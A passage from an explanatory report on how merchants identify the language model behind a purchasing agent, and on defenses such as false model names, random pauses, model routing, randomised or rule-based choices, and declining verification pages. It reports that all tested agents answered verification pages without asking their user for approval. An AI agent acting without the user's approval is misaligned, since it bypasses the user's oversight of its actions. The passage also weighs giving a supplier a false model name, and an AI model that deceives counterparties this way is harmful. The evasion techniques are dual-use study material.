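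| Instruction to give a false model name | Accuracy falls from 95% to 8% | 79% when it uses the prose if it has no sample of the named model's writing |
| Instruction to deny the model's identity or to send only raw JSON | AgentTrace stays above 94% | Not tested |
| Prompt with examples of another model's tool choices | AgentProv still detects the substitute | Not tested |
| Retraining on another model's tool choices | Substitute passes on the 48 sets of tools used in training | Substitute fails on 12 new sets |

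Once retrained on sessions with random pauses, the browsing classifier relied less on pause lengths and more on what the agent clicked. The prescribed procedure failed to hide which model was answering because each model still carried it out in its own way.

The identifier is more vulnerable to false names than this result suggests. The three false names belonged to real models outside the group of 15, so the identifier could detect that it had no samples of their writing. If the agent had claimed to be one of the 15, the identifier would have accepted the claim. Ignoring names and using only the prose would avoid this problem, and gave 77% accuracy. For the furniture maker, a false name is also a false statement to a supplier, so it may be better to leave the field empty if the form allows it.

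None of these studies appears to have measured how many tasks an agent still completed under each defense, so the drawbacks described here are inferred. Pauses of up to five seconds, averaging 2.5, would add about four minutes to a session of 100 actions, and some websites would log the agent out. A prescribed route can fail when a shop has an unusual layout, or make the agent miss a better product. Instructions about names and formats probably affect few tasks, but they hid very little from AgentTrace.

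### Routing the decisions

Routing does change the choices, because the merchant sees a mixture of two models' preferences. Wang and colleagues tested a service that claimed to offer GPT-4o but sent some requests to GPT-4o mini. AgentProv detected the substitute when the genuine model answered up to 40% of requests, but not when it answered 50%. With GPT-5.4 and its mini version, AgentProv already missed the substitute at 40%.

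They see this as a limit on fraud, since a provider that has to use the expensive model half the time saves less. This doesn't limit a furniture maker that only wants to hide its model, because it can pay for both. But the test only checked whether the choices differed from those of one known model, and with more samples it could detect a smaller difference.

Routing between equally capable models reduces task completion only slightly, but the models may give different weight to the user's wishes, as in the negotiations described earlier.

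### Drawing unimportant choices at random

The following defenses are reasoning from how the identifiers work, not tested results. The simplest is to let ordinary software answer questions that don't matter. If it draws one of J options at random, each option has probability 1/J whichever model the agent runs on. The likelihood ratio between any two models is then

(1/J) / (1/J) = 1

and the merchant learns nothing about the model from that question, however often it asks. A merchant who doesn't know about the defense may even name a wrong model with great confidence.

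The software has to make the draw itself, since models asked to choose at random have strong favorites. Its draw also has to replace the model's choice every time. Suppose there are ten options and the software draws at random only half the time. Model A's probability of picking birch falls from 0.9 to 0.5, and B's from 0.2 to 0.15. Three birches in a row would still favor A by about 37 to 1, although A would produce them less often.

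The protection covers only the questions that the software recognizes. If it catches nine of CAPTA's ten questions and lets the model answer the last, that answer can still identify the model, since a single question was enough to pick out the right model among seven about two-thirds of the time. If the base model decides which questions are unimportant, its decisions may differ from those of other models and also help identify it. A fixed list or a separate classifier would avoid this. CAPTA also includes invalid options, so a random draw might select a polar bear as an African animal and show the merchant that something other than a capable model is answering.

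Picking an animal at random does the furniture maker no harm, but picking a tool at random can make an agent fail more often, because tools that do the same job may not be equally reliable. Suppose three tools succeed 99%, 97% and 90% of the time. An agent that always uses the best one completes a task that needs five successful calls about 95% of the time, while one that chooses at random completes it about 79% of the time. Random choice can also go against the user's wishes. A furniture maker might mind having a different carrier every week, even if it never told the agent which one it prefers.

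### Fixed rules and a separate small model

A rule can follow the user's wishes more closely than a random draw. The furniture maker could have its software choose the cheapest carrier that delivers on time, breaking ties alphabetically. The choice doesn't depend on the base model, so the likelihood ratio is again one. The failure of the prescribed browsing procedure isn't evidence against this defense, because each model had to interpret and carry out those instructions itself.

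Rules fail in cases nobody foresaw. The cheapest carrier might not have a truck that fits into the furniture maker's yard, and a language model might have noticed this in the carrier's description. A merchant can also learn a rule and exploit it, for example by giving its most profitable carrier a name that starts with A.

The furniture maker could instead give all routine choices to one small model and keep that model when it changes the main one. CAPTA would then identify the small model, but that wouldn't help predict how the main model bargains. A small model handles unforeseen cases better than a rule, but it makes more mistakes than a large model and may be easier to mislead with an injected instruction. If the small model can return only an option's number, such an instruction can make it pick the wrong carrier but can't make it reveal the budget.

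The software can also keep some errors from reaching the merchant. Zhao and colleagues suggest that converting every tool call into standard JSON, or removing invisible characters, may partly suppress the failures that AgentTrace depends on, but they didn't test either method. Correct JSON should increase the number of completed tasks. Removing characters is riskier, because a reference number that must match exactly would no longer match, and standard Persian spelling uses one of these characters.

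### Declining the challenge

An agent can also refuse to answer a strange verification page, but none of the agents Yan and colleagues tested did. When the weather service came as an add-on whose description said verification might be necessary, all 28 pairs answered without asking the user for approval.

Yan and colleagues expect that some users will eventually refuse to answer CAPTA's questions or give misleading answers. They suggest mixing the questions with genuine CAPTCHAs, which an agent would have to solve to get access. Its answers to the CAPTCHAs would also help reveal whether it is cooperating. They didn't test how well this works. An agent that declines every such page would lose the service. If one supplier in ten used these pages and the furniture maker's agent declined them, the furniture maker would get no automatic quotes from those suppliers.

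An employee could answer the page instead, so that the answers reveal nothing about the model, and the purchasing agent could continue afterwards. This is easy for a company that buys plywood twice a year, but a shopping service with thousands of visits a day would need a large staff. The software, rather than the model, should decide when to call the employee, because models may differ in which pages they flag as suspicious.

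None of this hides the decisions that matter most. In the earlier pricing example, model A accepted $32 per sheet with probability 0.8 and model B with probability 0.3, so each acceptance favors A by about 2.7 to 1. Two acceptances in separate negotiations favor A by only about 7 to 1, but five favor it by about 135 to 1. The furniture maker can't make these decisions at random without sometimes paying too much or losing a good deal. It could replace them with a fixed limit of $31, which would hide the difference between the models, but a merchant could then find the limit with a few offers.
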